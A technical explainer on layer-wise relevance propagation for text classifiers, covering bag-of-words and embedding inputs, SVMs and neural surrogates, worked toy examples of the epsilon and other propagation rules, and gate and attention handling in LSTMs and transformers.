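# Layer-wise relevance propagation for text classifiers, and neural surrogates for support vector machines

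## Text classifiers, support vector machines and word relevance scores

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a classifier's output by dividing its score for an input among the parts of that input, working backward through a neural network one layer at a time. In a text classifier, each word gets a relevance score, which is positive if the word raised the classifier's score and negative if the word lowered it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and tried it on images. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) first applied it to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, using a network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic.

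Many text classifiers in use are not neural networks. The support vector machine (SVM) is older and still common, but it has no stack of layers through which layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) could pass relevance. Some practitioners therefore train a neural network to reproduce the SVM's outputs and apply LRP to that network. It is not obvious that an explanation of the network also holds for the SVM, and understanding why requires some knowledge of how both kinds of model process a document.

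### How a document becomes numbers

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are mostly single words. Arras and colleagues worked with 20Newsgroups, a public collection of 11,314 training posts and 7,532 test posts on twenty topics. They dropped punctuation and numbers and kept the first 400 tokens of each post.

The simplest numerical form is the bag-of-words, a long vector with one coordinate for every word in the vocabulary. Each coordinate records how often its word occurs in the document. Word order disappears: "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same vector. Raw counts also give far too much weight to words like "the", so most people use TF-IDF weights instead (term frequency times inverse document frequency). A common version is

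(1 + log tf) × log(N / df),

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in this document, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df is the number of documents that contain the word. The weight rises with use in the document and falls with use across the collection. Lecture slides from a course at York University, York University's *Vector Space Model*, give a nice pair of words to try this on. "Insurance" and "try" occur almost equally often in one collection, 10,440 and 10,422 times, but "insurance" sits in 3,997 documents and "try" in 8,760. With logarithms to base 10, the second factor comes out 0.34 higher for "insurance", whatever the size of the collection.

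A word embedding instead represents a word as a vector of numbers, usually a few hundred. A model learns these vectors from a large body of text, for example by predicting a missing word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that are close together. The widely used word2vec embeddings have 300 numbers per word and were trained on 100 billion words of Google News.

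Embeddings let a classifier handle words that don't appear in its training documents. In a longer follow-up, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) compared a bag-of-words SVM with a network that takes word2vec vectors as input. The word "weightlessness" occurs in none of the training posts, so the SVM gave it no relevance in a post about space, while the network did. But words with similar vectors can have opposite meanings, which is a problem when classifying reviews as good or bad. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Kim (2014) found that the nearest neighbour of "bad" in word2vec is "good", presumably because the two words fit the same grammatical slots. After Kim fine-tuned the vectors on movie reviews, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "terrible".

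Documents differ in length, but an SVM normally needs a vector of fixed length. One simple solution is to average the embeddings of all the words in the document. In *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, Gholizadeh and Zhou (2021) averaged 300-dimensional embeddings over each Yelp review and gave the result to an SVM that separated bad reviews from good ones. Each word in a review of n words contributes one nth of its vector to the average, and word order is lost, as it is in a bag-of-words. Averaging also makes the classifier harder to explain, because each of the 300 coordinates mixes all the words in the review, whereas each coordinate of a bag-of-words belongs to one word. Scores for the averaged coordinates would still have to be converted into scores for words.

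### The support vector machine

A linear SVM computes the score

f(x) = w·x + b,

where x is the document's vector, w is a vector of learned weights, one per coordinate, and b is a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The documents with a score of exactly zero form a flat boundary between the classes. Usually many boundaries would separate the training documents, and the SVM takes the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training documents on either side. Those nearest documents are the support vectors, and they alone fix the boundary. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the idea to data that no boundary separates perfectly, by allowing some training errors at a penalty.

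Arras and colleagues trained one linear SVM for each of twenty topics, to separate that topic from the rest. Together, the SVMs classified 80.10% of the test posts correctly, using TF-IDF vectors with 70,631 coordinates. Their best neural network classified 80.19% correctly. On topic classification, at least with a few thousand training documents, the linear SVM is almost as accurate as the neural network.

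Some classes have no flat boundary between them. The classical remedy is to map the data into a space with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary may exist. Done literally this gets out of hand. Cortes and Vapnik point out that polynomials of degree four or five over 200 inputs may call for a space of a billion dimensions. A kernel avoids the trip. It is a function k that takes two documents and directly returns the dot product they would have in the larger space. The score becomes a weighted sum over the support vectors:

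f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x).

Here xᵢ is the i-th support vector, yᵢ is its class (+1 or −1), and αᵢ is a positive weight from training.

The Gaussian kernel, one of the most common, is k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²). It measures the similarity of two documents by how close their vectors are. It equals 1 when the vectors coincide and drops toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant γ. With γ = 1, the kernel is 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.02 at 2, and about 0.0001 at 3. So a Gaussian SVM scores a new review by its similarity to stored reviews, which are its support vectors. Each nearby support vector moves the score toward its own class, and distant ones have little effect.

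### The convolutional text classifier

A small convolutional neural network (CNN) of the type Kim made popular recurs in this literature. In the version Arras and colleagues used, a 400-token post is represented as a matrix with one 300-number embedding per token, in reading order. The first layer has 800 filters. Each filter spans two consecutive words, so it has 600 weights, and it slides along the text, computing a weighted sum at each of the 399 positions. Filters always cover whole embeddings because, as *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) notes, each row of the matrix stands for a discrete word. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then sets negative values to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

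The network then keeps only the largest value that each filter produced anywhere in the text. This step, called max-pooling over positions, discards the position of the match and leaves one number per filter, however long the text is. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, works through an 11-token sentence in which pooling reduces nine sequences of differing lengths to nine numbers, which a fixed output layer can take as input. In the newsgroup network, 800 numbers remain. The last layer is linear and computes one weighted sum of these numbers for each of the twenty topics. A softmax function can turn the sums into probabilities, but LRP starts from the sums themselves.

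Kim's networks used windows of three, four and five words, with 100 filters for each size. On a set of movie reviews, a network that started from random word vectors reached 76.1% accuracy, while one with fixed word2vec vectors reached 81.0%.

Each filter in this network responds to neighbouring words together, so the network can distinguish "not good" from "good" followed many words later by "not", which an average of embeddings cannot do. Max-pooling keeps only one window per filter. Arras and colleagues credit this for the CNN's sparse explanations, in which most words in a post have relevance scores at or near zero.

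### Dividing a score and measuring its slope

A word-level explanation assigns each word in a document a number that shows how the word affected the classifier's score. There are several ways to choose these numbers, and two of them are easy to confuse.

Suppose a linear bag-of-words classifier gives bad reviews positive scores. The weight of "bland" is +3, that of "slow" is +1 and that of "delicious" is −2, and the bias b is 0. A review contains "slow" and "delicious" once each, but not "bland". With word counts as inputs, its score is 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier labels it a good review. Each word's share of the score is its term in this sum, which is +1 for "slow", −2 for "delicious" and 0 for "bland".

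Sensitivity analysis scores each input by the squared derivative of the output with respect to that input, which in a linear model is the squared weight. "Slow" gets 1, "delicious" gets 4, and "bland" gets 9, the highest score, even though the review does not contain it. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, use the same comparison, x·w against w², to argue that a feature should count as relevant only if it is present and the classifier reacts to it. In their example of a scooter photograph, sensitivity analysis highlighted stretches of empty street, where adding something shaped like a motorbike would have raised the classifier's score.

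The slope shows which small changes to the input would change the output most. This is a little odd for text, because a slightly shifted embedding is usually not the embedding of any word. Squaring the slope also removes its sign, so the score doesn't show whether a word counts for or against a topic. In one newsgroup post about space, Arras and colleagues found that LRP marked "ride" as strong evidence against every displayed topic except motorcycles, while sensitivity analysis gave the word a mild positive highlight.

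Gradients seem even less useful for explaining kernel SVMs. In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) plot the score of a Gaussian SVM in two dimensions. The score peaks and dips close to the training points, where the gradient often does not point toward the class boundary.

A division of the score can add up to the right total without being sensible, as a counterexample from Bach and colleagues shows when applied to the toy review. Splitting the score of −1 in proportion to the absolute size of each term gives "slow" −1/3 and "delicious" −2/3. The sum is still correct, but "slow" now counts as evidence for a good review. Conservation only requires the relevance at every layer to sum to the output score. Many divisions satisfy this, so the propagation rules have to determine which one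 is used.

### One document or the whole classifier

These numbers all concern a single document, so they are a local explanation. A global explanation describes the classifier as a whole, for instance by listing the words that matter most for a class. The usual method is to combine local scores from many documents.

The method of combining word scores across documents affects which words rank highest. Arras and colleagues ran LRP over the whole test set, sorted the individual word scores and took the top thirty words for each topic. For the CNN, "spacecraft" and "orbit" ranked highest for the topic of space. For the linear SVM, "she" ranked twentieth for the topic of medicine because of one post in which it occurs 18 times. Gholizadeh and Zhou instead averaged each word's scores over the reviews and filtered out rare words, using a threshold of 20. Averaging reduces the influence of a single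 unusual document, but it can also hide a word that is highly relevant in only a few contexts.

Either approach loses some information. Gholizadeh and Zhou observe that the absence of a word can affect a prediction, and that a list of single words does not separate a word's own effect from the joint effect of a phrase.

### The missing layers

LRP, as Bach and colleagues define it, assumes that the classifier can be broken down into several layers of computation, as the text CNN can. A linear SVM on a bag-of-words hardly needs such layers, because its score is already a sum with one term per word. Word relevance is harder to compute for an SVM with a nonlinear kernel, because its score is generally not such a sum.

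A kernel SVM has layers in a limited sense. Cortes and Vapnik described its decision function as "a two layer network", which compares the input with each support vector and then takes a weighted sum of the results. The weighted sum is easy to divide up, but the comparisons are not, because each one takes in the whole document and returns a single number, the similarity to some training document. There are no intermediate features between the words and that number that could carry relevance back, which Bley and colleagues call "the absence of latent representations".

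Bach and colleagues had already decomposed the scores of kernel SVMs for images in 2015. Their decomposition is exact if the kernel is a sum with one term per coordinate, like the linear kernel. The Gaussian kernel is a product with one factor per coordinate, so it doesn't divide into separate contributions from each coordinate. For such kernels, they used a linear approximation around a nearby point where the score is zero.

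Two other routes bring LRP to an SVM. The first is neuralization, which rewrites the trained SVM as a neural network with the same decision boundary. Bley and colleagues do this for Gaussian SVMs with a three-layer network that they build directly from the support vectors and their weights, without any retraining. (One can also skip LRP and use a general-purpose method such as SHAP, which perturbs the input many times and watches the output. Bley and colleagues object that this is slow and can be inaccurate.)

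The second route is to train a neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate the SVM. Gholizadeh and Zhou, who worked in the model risk group at the bank Wells Fargo, trained a CNN on the labels their SVM predicted and then ran LRP on the CNN. They do not state which kernel the SVM used. If it was linear, they could easily have divided the SVM's score among the words directly.

The surrogate CNN has layers and an embedding for every word, so relevance propagation can give each word a score. Unlike the SVM it imitates, the CNN takes word order into account, because its filters cover two to four neighbouring words at a time. Shuffling the words of a review can therefore change the CNN's score but not the SVM's, which is computed from the average of the embeddings.

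## How relevance is propagated through a convolutional text classifier

Arras and colleagues explain a CNN's prediction in four steps. They replace each word of the document with its embedding, run the network forward to get a score for every class, use LRP to propagate one of those scores back to the embeddings, and add up the relevance values in each word's embedding. The first two steps are ordinary classification with a trained network, and the backward pass does not change its weights.

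Suppose a network small enough to work through by hand detects complaints in restaurant reviews, and its input is "the awful food". The word embeddings have two coordinates instead of 300: (0.5, 0) for "the", (0, 2) for "awful" and (1, 1) for "food". The network has no biases and two filters, each spanning two words. Filter A has weights (0, 1) for the first word in its window and (1, 0) for the second. Filter B has weights (1, 0) for the first word and (0, 1) for the second.

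The text has two windows, "the awful" and "awful food". On "awful food", filter A adds the second coordinate of "awful", which is 2, to the first coordinate of "food", which is 1. The other values follow in the same way:

| | "the awful" | "awful food" | Pooled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter B | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

No value is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing, and max-pooling keeps the larger value in each row. The output weights for the complaint class are 2 for filter A and −1 for filter B, so the score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2.5 = 3.5.

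### The score before softmax

The toy network has one output, but the newsgroup network has twenty, and LRP explains one output at a time. Arras and colleagues set the relevance of the target class to its score and the relevance of every other class to zero. To explain a second class, they run the backward pass again from that class's score. The target is often the predicted class, but Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the true class can be more informative when a document is misclassified.

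The backward pass starts from the score before softmax because probabilities saturate. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a network that adds two inputs and applies a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The paper's method credits inputs with the change in the output relative to a reference. Here the reference sets both inputs to zero, which gives an output of 0.5. If the inputs are 100 and 0, the output is 1, and the first input gets credit for the whole rise of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the output is still 1, so each gets only 0.25. The first input's credit halves even though it contributes 100 to the sum before the sigmoid in both cases. Similarly, if the backward pass started from the probability, each additional complaint in a long, angry review would reduce the credit given to the others.

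Starting before softmax also has a drawback, because a word that raises every class's score by the same amount gets positive relevance for every class even though it doesn't affect the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues fix this by subtracting from each output weight its average over the classes, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a two-class network, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so it makes sense to explain that difference.

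### Conservation and the epsilon rule

For the text CNN, conservation means

score of the target class = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σⱼ,ₜ Rⱼ,ₜ = Σᵢ,ₜ Rᵢ,ₜ.

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of filter j's pooled value, Rⱼ,ₜ is the relevance of filter j's output at position t, and Rᵢ,ₜ is the relevance of coordinate i of the word at position t.

The output layer and the convolutional layer both compute weighted sums, so one rule can serve for both. Take a unit with relevance R that computes z = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ + b from n inputs. In the version that Arras and colleagues use, the epsilon rule gives input i the relevance

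Rᵢ = R × [xᵢwᵢ + (b + ε·sign(z)) / n] / [z + ε·sign(z)].

The main term is xᵢwᵢ, the input's contribution to the sum. The bias b belongs to no input, so it is split equally among them. The stabilizer ε, which Arras and colleagues set to 0.01, has the same sign as z and keeps the divisor away from zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. It is also split equally, so the n shares add up to exactly R. In the newsgroup network, n is 800 at the output layer, one for each filter, and 600 at the convolutional layer, one for each embedding coordinate in a two-word window. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of its shares from those units.

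The toy network has no biases, and ε can be small enough to ignore. Filter A contributes 6 to the score and filter B contributes −2.5, so of the relevance of 3.5, filter A gets (6/3.5) × 3.5 = 6 and filter B gets (−2.5/3.5) × 3.5 = −2.5.

### From the filters back to the words

Max-pooling has a rule of its own. The position where the filter had its largest value takes all of the filter's relevance, and every other position gets zero:

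Rⱼ,ₜ = Rⱼ if position t has the largest value of filter j, and 0 otherwise.

Arras and colleagues call this "winner-take-all". It makes sense because the other positions did not affect the pooled value. In the example, filter A's relevance of 6 goes to "awful food" and filter B's −2.5 goes to "the awful".

The epsilon rule then divides each window's relevance among its coordinates. Filter A's value of 3 came from 2 in "awful" and 1 in "food", so the 6 splits into 4 and 2. Filter B's value of 2.5 came from 0.5 in "the" and 2 in "awful", so the −2.5 splits into −0.5 and −2. The last step adds up the coordinates of each word:

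| Word | From filter A | From filter B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| awful | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| food | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | −2.5 | 3.5 |

*FIND* (2020), which describes a way for people to debug text classifiers, also combines the epsilon rule with a sum over each word vector.

"The" has a negative score because it raised the value of filter B, which has an output weight of −1. Anything that raises that filter lowers the complaint score. The sign of a word's relevance therefore depends on the whole path from the word to the output.

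"Awful" and "food" both have a relevance of 2, but "food" has a single contribution of 2, while "awful" has a contribution of 4 and another of −2 from filter B. A word with contributions of 100 and −98 would also have a relevance of 2, and all three words would be the same colour in a highlighted text. Both contributions to "awful" fall on its second coordinate, so even a list of coordinate scores would not reveal the conflict. Finding it requires keeping each filter's contributions separate.

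### Why most words get little or nothing

If we add a fourth word, "here", with embedding (0.2, 0.1), the new window, "food here", gives 1.2 for filter A and 1.1 for filter B. Both values are positive but smaller than the existing maxima of 3 and 2.5, so the score stays at 3.5 and "here" gets zero relevance. Any word outside every winning window also gets zero relevance, however long the review is.

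The newsgroup network has 800 filters and at most 399 windows per post, so every window could in principle be the maximum for some filter. The number of windows therefore doesn't fully explain why most words receive relevance near zero. Many filters must also have their maxima in the same few windows, or the filters with maxima elsewhere must have little effect on the class.

A word can also score zero and still be important to the meaning of the text. If a review contains "awful food" twice, both occurrences give filter A the same value, and a strict winner-take-all rule gives all the relevance to one of them. The CNN's scores belong to positions in the text, so the same word can have a high score in one sentence and zero in the next.

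In *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020) compared relevance scores from a text CNN with those from LIME, a method that removes words at random and observes how the prediction changes. In "any grandmother can make a roasted chicken better than this one", no filter had its maximum in a window containing "can", so the word's relevance was zero. LIME gave it a small score. They count this in favour of relevance propagation, since "can" had no impact on the output. That is true of the sentence as written, but removing "can" puts "grandmother" next to "make" and creates windows that the original sentence didn't have, so LIME's score could reflect a real effect of the removal.

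### Gradient times input

In the toy network, there is a shorter way to get the same scores. The epsilon rule divides by the value of a unit at each layer, but the relevance arriving at that unit is proportional to the same value, so the two cancel. Write vⱼ for the output weight of filter j and xⱼ for its pooled value. The filter's relevance is xⱼvⱼ. Input i of its winning window gets the fraction xᵢwᵢⱼ/xⱼ of that, which leaves

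xᵢ × wᵢⱼ × vⱼ.

The derivative of the score with respect to an input coordinate is the product of the weights, summed over the filters whose winning window contains that coordinate. So the coordinate's relevance is its value times this derivative.

For "the", the gradient is (−1, 0), and its dot product with (0.5, 0) is −0.5. For "awful", filter A contributes (0, 2) and filter B contributes (0, −1), so the gradient is (0, 1), and its dot product with (0, 2) is 2. For "food", the gradient is (2, 0) and the dot product is also 2.

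Shrikumar and colleagues derived this equality for networks with piecewise linear activation functions, including max-pooling, as ε goes to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved more generally that the epsilon rule always multiplies the input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the slope of each activation function f. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't. For a sigmoid, they can differ greatly. At z = 0.01 the slope is 0.25 but the ratio is about 50, because a sigmoid returns roughly 0.5 there. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful scores with sigmoids, and they suspect that these very large ratios are the cause.

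Because of this equality, any deep learning library can produce the relevance scores by computing a gradient and multiplying it by the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends this method partly because it involves no division and so needs no stabilizer. The equality also means that each relevance score is a linear estimate of how much the classifier's score would fall if the input became zero. The estimate can be wrong for a whole word, because zeroing the word may move a filter's maximum to a different window. This matters for tests that delete words.

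Sensitivity analysis squares the same gradient:

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)².

Arras and colleagues add these squares over each word's coordinates. In the example, this gives 1 for "the", 1 for "awful" and 4 for "food". The total of 6 is the squared length of the gradient and has no particular relation to the score of 3.5. "The" and "awful" get the same relevance, although "the" lowers the complaint score and "awful" raises it.

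### Biases and larger values of epsilon

Real networks have biases, which the literature handles in two ways. One is to leave the bias's contribution out of the words' relevance. If filter A has a bias of 1, its pooled value rises to 4 and the score to 5.5. Gradient times input still gives the words −0.5, 2 and 2, because adding a constant doesn't change the gradient. These sum to 3.5, and the remaining 2 comes from the bias. The epsilon rule in Ancona and colleagues likewise includes the bias in the divisor but not in any input's share. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes relevance as conserved except for the part that biases and stabilizers absorb.

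Arras and colleagues instead spread the bias evenly over the window. Filter A now has a relevance of 8, including 2 from the bias, which is split into 0.5 for each of the window's four coordinates. "Awful" and "food" both rise to 3, "the" stays at −0.5, and the total is 5.5. Relevance is still conserved but no longer equals gradient times input. The first coordinate of "awful" also receives 0.5, although its value and its weight in filter A are both zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists as a general weakness of LRP that some rules can assign relevance to an input with no effect on the output.

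The choice matters because a bias can offset a change of origin. If we add 1 to every coordinate of every embedding in the original example and give both filters a bias of −2, the network computes the same score as before for any text. But gradient times input now gives −1.5 for "the", 3 for "awful" and 4 for "food", so "food" now outranks "awful". Spreading the biases evenly restores the original relevance scores here, but only because each filter's weights for each word add up to 1. Arras and colleagues subtracted the mean from their embeddings before training, so preprocessing also determined where zero lies in their network.

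The size of ε also affects the scores. In the common version of the rule, where the stabilizer keeps its own share, a unit with a positive value z passes on only z/(z + ε) of its relevance. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes this as replacing the sharp step in the ReLU's gradient with an attenuated one. If ε is 1 in the toy network without biases, the output unit passes on 78% of its relevance, filter A 75% and filter B 71%. The words get −0.28, 1.22 and 1.17, for a total of 2.11 instead of 3.5. With ε at 0.01, the total is 3.48. (In the version of Arras and colleagues the total stays at 3.5, but as ε grows, the division approaches an even split.)

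The loss is largest for weakly active units. With ε at 1, a filter with a value of 0.1 passes on only 9% of its relevance. This can be useful when weak activations are mostly noise. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compared ε values of 0.01, 1 and 100 on two image collections by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with random colours and measuring how fast the classifier's score fell. An ε of 1 did best on both, which is some evidence that plain gradient times input isn't the best choice for deep image networks. It is weak evidence about a text CNN with one convolutional layer, where little noise can build up between the output and the words. A good value also depends on the scale of the activations, so an ε of 1 can have almost no effect in one network and remove most of the relevance in another.

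### Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently

The epsilon rule gives positive and negative contributions equal treatment. In deep image networks this tends to produce noisy explanations, and two other rules for linear layers were designed to control the balance. The gamma rule increases the positive weights:

Rᵢ = R × xᵢ(wᵢ + γwᵢ⁺) / Σₗ xₗ(wₗ + γwₗ⁺).

Here w⁺ equals w if the weight is positive and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0, positive and negative weights count equally, as in the epsilon rule. As γ grows, negative contributions matter less.

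The alpha-beta rule divides the relevance separately among the positive contributions, zᵢ⁺, and the negative ones, zᵢ⁻:

Rᵢ = R × (α zᵢ⁺ / Σₗ zₗ⁺ − β zᵢ⁻ / Σₗ zₗ⁻), with α − β = 1.

The condition on α and β preserves total relevance as long as the unit has contributions of both signs. Samek and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 give "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps" for images. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes that the gamma rule approaches this case as γ goes to infinity.

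Applying each rule to the toy network's output layer, and dividing the filters' relevance in proportion to the inputs as before, gives these scores:

| Rule at the output layer | Filter A | Filter B | the | awful | food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, ε near 0 | 6 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 4.42 | −0.92 | −0.18 | 2.21 | 1.47 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 7 | −3.5 | −0.7 | 1.87 | 2.33 |
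| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.17 |

The words' relevance scores add up to 3.5 in every row, so all four rules satisfy conservation, but the most relevant word depends on the rule. "Awful" and "food" tie under the epsilon rule, "awful" leads under the gamma rule, and "food" leads under the alpha-beta rule with α = 2. In the last row, "the" no longer counts as evidence against a complaint. Anyone who publishes a ranking of words from LRP should therefore state the rule and its constants.

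Ignoring negative contributions causes another problem when the target score is negative, as it often is in a classifier that separates two classes by the sign of one score. Suppose two filters contribute 2 and −5.5, for a score of −3.5. With α = 1 and β = 0, only the filter that contributed 2 receives relevance, and it receives all −3.5, so evidence for the class appears as evidence against it.

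Both rules also assume inputs that are zero or positive. That holds for the outputs of a ReLU but not for word embeddings, whose coordinates are often negative. For example, two inputs of −1 with weights 1 and −2 contribute −1 and 2, so the unit's value is 1. With γ = 1, the positive weight doubles, the contributions become −2 and 2, and the divisor is zero. The rule is meant to favour positive contributions, but here it has strengthened the negative one. In their chapter, Samek and colleagues recommend other rules for a first layer with such inputs. One of them, the w² rule, divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. It doesn't use the input values, so in a text CNN a given filter would divide its relevance between the words of its window in the same way, whatever the words were.

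For image networks, the chapter recommends combining rules, with the epsilon rule near the output and gamma or alpha-beta in the convolutional layers below. A text CNN of Kim's type has only one convolutional layer, which takes the embeddings directly, so there is little reason to combine rules. Samek and colleagues note that the epsilon rule worked well for this kind of network, citing the newsgroup experiments, and it is the sensible default. With a small ε and the biases kept separate, the rule is equivalent to gradient times input.

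### Phrases

A score for each word can't show whether the words acted separately or together. For example, a filter that responds to "not good" might compute max(0, n + g − 1), where n is 1 if the first word is "not" and g is 1 if the second is "good". It returns 1 for the phrase and 0 if either word is missing. A second filter might compute max(0, 0.5n + 0.5g), so that each word adds 0.5 regardless of the other. For the text "not good", both filters return 1, and the epsilon rule, with the bias spread evenly, gives each word a score of 0.5 in both cases.

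The chapter by Samek and colleagues gives a more general example, the function f(x, y) = x·y, whose inputs "only matter jointly" near zero. Any division of such a product between x and y is partly a matter of convention. Recurrent networks and transformers contain many such products and need their own propagation rules.

A simple partial remedy for a one-dimensional CNN is to stop the backward pass before it reaches the words. Each pooled value comes from one window, so its relevance can stay with the phrase in that window. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze do this in a variant called LRP-A, which adds the relevance of filters that have their maxima in the same window. With the epsilon rule's values, "awful food" in the toy review would score 6 and "the awful" would score −2.5. These scores show the conflict over "awful", which was not visible in the word scores. They still don't show whether a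 phrase has an effect beyond the separate effects of its words, and overlapping phrases can be awkward to read.

LRP-A also changes the divisor. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze consider a unit with contributions of −3, 2, 1 and −1, which add up to −1. Dividing by −1 gives 3, −2, −1 and 1, so the input that lowered the sum the most appears to support it the most. They therefore divide by the sum of the absolute values, 7, and get −0.43, 0.28, 0.14 and −0.14. On one misclassified sentence, the signs of the new scores matched LIME's better than the standard rule's did.

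The flipped signs are a consequence of where the backward pass starts. If the unit is an output and its relevance is its own score of −1, multiplying by the fractions gives −3, 2, 1 and −1, with every sign correct. The signs come out wrong only if the starting relevance is positive while the sum is negative, and this can happen when the pass starts from a probability. In the notation of Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze, it does start from the output after the final activation function. Starting before softmax would have solved the problem without a new divisor. The new divisor also gives up conservation, because the four fractions add up to −0.14 instead of 1. (Some researchers relax conservation on purpose. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) mentions an earlier rule, Relative LRP, that avoids small divisors by conserving relevance only up to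 a constant factor.)

Comparing classes can also change the ranking of phrases. For networks with a softmax output, Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze take a phrase's relevance for the target class and subtract its average relevance for the other classes. In "great pocket pc phone combination", which their network classified as positive, the word "great" had a relevance of 0.082 for the positive class, and the phrase "great pocket pc" had 0.079. But the phrase counted more heavily against the negative class, with a relevance of −0.113 compared with −0.097 for "great". After the subtraction, the phrase ranked above the single word, at 0.192 to 0.179.

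They then use the phrase scores to look for a shorter explanation. A set of supporting phrases is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when they switch off the filters behind all the other supporting phrases. A phrase is necessary if switching off its own filters changes the prediction. In "soggy and not good", the phrase "not good" was both sufficient and necessary for the negative label. These tests go further than dividing up the score, because they require running the network again with some filters disabled.

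## Propagation rules for recurrent networks and transformers

The epsilon rule divides relevance among the terms of a weighted sum, and a text CNN consists mostly of weighted sums. Recurrent networks and transformers also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the text. Every version of LRP for these networks needs a convention for dividing relevance between the two factors, and the word scores depend on which convention is used.

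### Gates in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory vector along. In the LSTM (long short-term memory), a very common type, gates control what enters and leaves the memory. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and its own previous state. Each coordinate of the memory changes according to

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ,

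where gₜ is the new content, iₜ is the gate that admits it, and fₜ is the gate that retains the old content.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed a simple rule for a product of a gate and a signal, z = z_gate × z_signal:

R_gate = 0 and R_signal = R.

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) and *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) both give the signal all the relevance of its product with the gate. The stated reason is that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, by setting the size of the product. Suppose the memory's relevance equals its value, which is 5. The old content contributes 3, and the new content, 4, is multiplied by a gate of 0.5 and contributes 2. The epsilon rule then gives the new content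 a relevance of 2. If the gate had been 0.1, the new content would have contributed and received only 0.4.

A flaw in the rule is that it gives a word no relevance for its effect on a gate. If "not" lowers the gate on "good" from 1 to 0.1, "good" correctly gets a small score, but "not" gets nothing for lowering the gate, even though removing "not" would change the output a lot.

The rule still gave negations sensible scores when Arras and colleagues applied it to an LSTM that reads sentences in both directions. They used 2,210 test sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of movie reviews. In explanations of the class "very negative", "not" and "n't" had negative relevance before "waste" or "horrible" and positive relevance before "funny" or "good". Under this rule, relevance can reach a word only through signals, so at least part of the negation must have passed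 through the signals in this network.

Across the test set, LRP's ten highest-scoring words for "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", but also "screen" and "wall". Sensitivity analysis ranked "broken-down" first and also had "lackadaisical" and "mournfully" in its top ten. The LSTM was only moderately accurate, classifying 82.9% of sentences correctly as positive or negative, so some of the odd words may be due to the network rather than the explanation methods.

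### Products in a transformer

A transformer processes all the tokens of a text together. In each layer, it computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at position j with the key at every position i, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average of the values:

Zⱼᵢ = qⱼ·kᵢ / √d,

Aⱼᵢ = exp(Zⱼᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Zⱼₖ),

Oⱼ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ vᵢ.

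Here d is the length of the key vectors, Z contains the attention logits, and A contains the attention weights. The second line is a softmax inside the network rather than at its output. The first and third lines multiply quantities that depend on the text. Transformers also contain normalization layers, which rescale each vector by its standard deviation or a similar measure of its size.

For a text CNN with ReLUs, gradient times input gives the same scores as the epsilon rule with a tiny ε and separate biases. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that gradient times input fails to conserve relevance in a transformer. The failure is worst at normalization layers, where

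relevance of the inputs = ε / (ε + variance) × relevance of the outputs.

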